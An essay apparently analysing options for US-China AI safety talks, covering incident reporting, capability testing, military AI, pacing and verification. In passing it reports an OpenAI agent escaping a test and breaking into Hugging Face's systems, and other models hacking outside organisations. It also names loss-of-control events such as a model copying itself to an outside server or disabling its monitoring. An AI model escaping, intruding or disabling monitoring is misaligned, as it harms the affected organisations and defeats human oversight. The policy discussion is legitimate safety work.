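In the reverse case, the agent might run on a downloaded copy of a Chinese open model. The developer would have no record of its use, and Beijing would have nothing to report. The duty to call should therefore fall on the country where the operator is, wherever the model came from. An open model could also help contain an agent. When an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defenders contained it with help from a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Xiao.

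It is fairly easy to check whether a channel works. The two sides could publish the results of monthly test calls, and hacked companies and hospitals could compare the official incident counts with their own experience. The main objection is that China won't answer. It may not, but an unanswered test call would reveal the problem before an emergency, and two technical agencies can discuss a hacked hospital more easily than two presidents can discuss a collision at sea. The two governments first need to define an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash.

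### Comparing tests for dangerous capabilities

Both governments need to know before a model's release whether it can help design a pathogen or evade its operators' control. The United States has more experience testing for these dangers, but China has more experience with regulation because it has required registration and testing of models for four years. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how China's regulatory system works, even though they should reject the censorship it serves.

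Sharing AI safety tests can reveal how to make models more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of how well a model assists cyberattacks can also help train a model to assist them better. Evaluators also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, since a weak attempt would miss a danger. Sharing these techniques also shares capabilities. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their products.

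Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four kinds of joint work by what each could reveal to a rival. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices therefore falls in one of the two harder areas. The two sides could still safely discuss some practices, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen the test questions or how to test for false and biased answers.

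Compliance would be hard to check because either side could withhold its best tests. Both could partly address this by testing the same open model, which anyone can download, and comparing results. If one team repeatedly missed dangers that the other found, it would either be withholding what it knew or need help with its testing.

The serious objection to this exchange is that safety methods can also make a technology more useful. The same objection applied to warhead locks, and RAND notes that Washington withheld them from Pakistan for a similar reason. Washington had shared the basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sheehan replies that if a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Few techniques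 will have such clear figures, but the principle gives officials a way to sort topics, and it favours starting with protocols and definitions.

### A written rule on military AI

Neither government wants software to start a war that its leaders did not choose, but McGuire doubts that the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons can be extended to other military uses of AI. He thinks the decision to use nuclear weapons is probably "a class of one", the only military decision where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

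Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes to build on Lima by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. Early warning is the obvious place to start, because the Lima sentence did not cover it.

For conventional forces, the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen would need wording that somebody could break. Here is an invented example:

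> Except during armed conflict between the two countries, neither side will allow an AI system to attack the other's crewed ships or aircraft, or any target on the other's territory, unless a named officer has approved that target within the past hour.

A ship's gun would still be allowed to shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a missile has no crew. A commander would not be allowed to launch a swarm of drones and let it choose Chinese or American ships to attack six hours later. The text of the agreement would reveal very little about either side's weapons. Neither side would permit inspections of the weapons, because these would reveal a great deal.

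Outsiders could check whether each government had put the rule into its own military regulations. After a shooting, investigators could ask which officer approved it and when, but they could not detect a secret system that had never fired.

Commanders would object that obeying the rule would put their side at a disadvantage. Jamming would cut drones off from the officer who must approve their targets, and in a war over Taiwan the slower side might lose. The opening words of the example address this objection by limiting the rule to peacetime patrols, when speed matters less and a mistaken attack could start the war. Each side therefore gives up little by keeping the rule. But the rule would not apply once fighting began, when armed forces will most want to rely on AI.

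### A joint statement on loss of control

Chinese officials now talk about loss of control more readily than they did at Geneva. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should take the risks of AI seriously and always keep it under human control. Ambassador Xie Feng has spoken of checking the brakes before setting off. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements, including one that AI could replace humankind in the long term. MIRI is an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, and it was looking for encouraging signs.

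Self-interest may matter more than any of this. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten Communist Party rule. It suggests that Beijing probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which Beijing believes it can handle, than about an American laboratory in a hurry. Trump called AI "almost completely good" at the Shenzhen summit but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. So he could presumably sign a mildly worded statement.

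The two sides would first have to agree on what they were worried about, because Chinese writers use "loss of control" in several senses. Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. It called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition, and said Washington must show that any rules bind American companies, with outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, since the government has already held back some American models and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. That assessment is generous, because the federal rules are secret and Illinois is only one state.

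A statement of concern would reveal no secrets, but it would contain no commitment that either government could break. A stronger statement would list events, such as a model copying itself to an outside server or disabling its monitoring. Each government would commit to making developers report these events and to publishing the total every year. Journalists, employees and rival companies could then challenge a suspiciously low number.

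The think tank also proposes that both governments promise to publish their research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and on control. It argues that such methods give nobody a lasting advantage, and that Americans might gain by publishing even if China did not, because Chinese models would become safer. RAND's evidence slightly weakens this argument, because training on human ratings, one of the best-known alignment methods, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values.

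A joint statement would give officials a mandate for talks, though it would not limit either government's conduct. That mandate is worth having only if the text specifies what the officials should discuss. The statement could also supply the agreed definition of an incident that the incident channel needs anyway.

### Pacing

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter on pacing, which urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". The letter did not specify how. Governments could delay a training run until its safeguards passed a test, cap the computing power that goes into one model, or limit how far AI systems may develop their own successors without supervision.

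OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Both had paused training on new models in July, after their models hacked outside organisations, and then largely resumed it with stronger safeguards. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. Neither company has begun a formal pause alone. The shared interest is time for safety work to catch up. Whether that interest changes a government's conduct depends on what each side expects to gain, as a small numerical example shows.

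| A country's own choice | The other country paces | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each number is what the country making the choice gains. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other side pacing. Pacing then brings 4*p* on average, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. A country that puts the chance at 50 per cent will race, because racing brings 2.5 and pacing brings 2, but at 80 per cent it will pace, because pacing brings 3.2 and racing brings 2.8.

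A credible statement could therefore matter, but a bare promise might not, because a country that plans to race would make it too (it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other side paces). An observer's estimate that the country will pace will change only with evidence that a racer would often withhold, such as access to its test results. Suppose a country that intends to pace always opens its results, and one that intends to race does so a third of the time. An observer who initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the country will pace should raise that to 75 per cent after seeing open results, which is enough to make pacing the observer's better choice.

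If the gain from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always greater than the 4*p* from pacing. Even a country certain that its rival will pace does better by racing, with 5 against 4. Only enforcement or different payoffs can change that, so even a sincere statement doesn't help. If inspectors had an even chance of catching a lone racer, and it then faced a penalty of 4, racing alone would bring 5 − 2 = 3 on average, and a credible promise could matter again.

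### Which payoffs are real

On 8 September Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, that is a low estimate of *p*, which Chinese conduct could raise, and the Center for American Progress sees some hope in this reading. But Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" implies that racing alone is the best outcome. McGuire thinks China has the same preference. He expects Beijing to reject or break any limit while it thinks it can catch up, so he wants to change its payoffs by force.

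The Center for American Progress's position is closer to the version in which a country that races alone scores 3. It says the two sides don't need to trust each other, only to understand what they would lose if they lost control. Sheehan avoids the problem by choosing measures that each country should take whatever the other does. This works for better testing but not for slowing down, because how much a country loses by slowing down depends on whether its rival does too.

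There is little public evidence for or against Bessent's claim about China. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing had put AI safety on its agenda but that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". The Center for American Progress recommends simply asking Beijing whether it is open to pacing.

Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and nothing if it loses control. Once the chance of losing control exceeds one in five, racing alone is worth less than 4 on average, and a credible promise can matter. Evidence of danger may therefore do more to encourage pacing than any pledge. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, says that honestly showing what Americans are seeing and how they are responding is "a huge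 way to influence China." The Center for American Progress proposes opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in.

The example leaves out that the leading country has more to lose from a pause than the follower, and that American companies are also racing one another. The US government has some power over these companies. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, and the company withdrew one from the public for weeks. But that order affected a release, and pacing would require control over the work inside companies' laboratories.

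### How a promise to slow down could be checked

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Researchers have proposed devices that would record how chips are used, and ways to prove that a model was trained on a particular set of data. Bucknall and colleagues stress that verification can be limited to checking a claim the developer has already made, so it need not uncover anything new. They compare this kind of verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution.

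Inspectors could still learn too much, for example about a data centre's security. A rival that helped design the checking system might also hide a weakness in it and use that to fake compliance. The proposed remedy is to develop the system in public and pay people who find flaws.

McGuire says that any agreement on AI safety would be impossible to verify. For now, he is largely right about agreements to slow AI development. Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware verification as nascent and mathematical proofs of safety as inadequate for language models. A cap on computing power would also become less effective each year as developers learned to do more with less, and a government might hide a data centre. But the two countries could start joint research on verification without promising to slow down, and it is one of the areas where cooperation would reveal the least to the other side.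 In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, their governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting such tests, which they had delayed partly because they disagreed about how to verify it.

### Chips for safety

McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about much else, but like Singer they all reject giving China chips in return for cooperation on AI safety. Sheehan argues that safety problems change constantly, and that people who work on them half-heartedly, as a favour to another country, will not solve them. McGuire argues that the trade would help China catch up and leave Americans relying on its goodwill.

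The case for a trade begins with Beijing's repeated requests for chips. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that the export controls have failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. If he is right about the controls, Washington would give up little by relaxing them. Trump may relax them anyway. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he told Fox News in November that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, and he did not ask for anything on safety in return.

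But the offer is worth less now than it was at Geneva. Bessent said in November that China was still ordering few H200s, according to The Straits Times. Washington would have to offer newer chips or the tools to make them, and Congress might not allow it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and one analyst told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises.

Renting computing power to Chinese companies would be better than selling them chips. The companies would use data centres under American control, and Washington could end the contract if Beijing broke the agreement, whereas it could not take back chips already sold. But Chinese security officials already distrust chips that pass through American hands, and they would hardly welcome a supply that Washington could switch off. The Commerce Department also restricted this kind of access on 16 November, so the administration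 would have to reverse its newest rule to make the offer.
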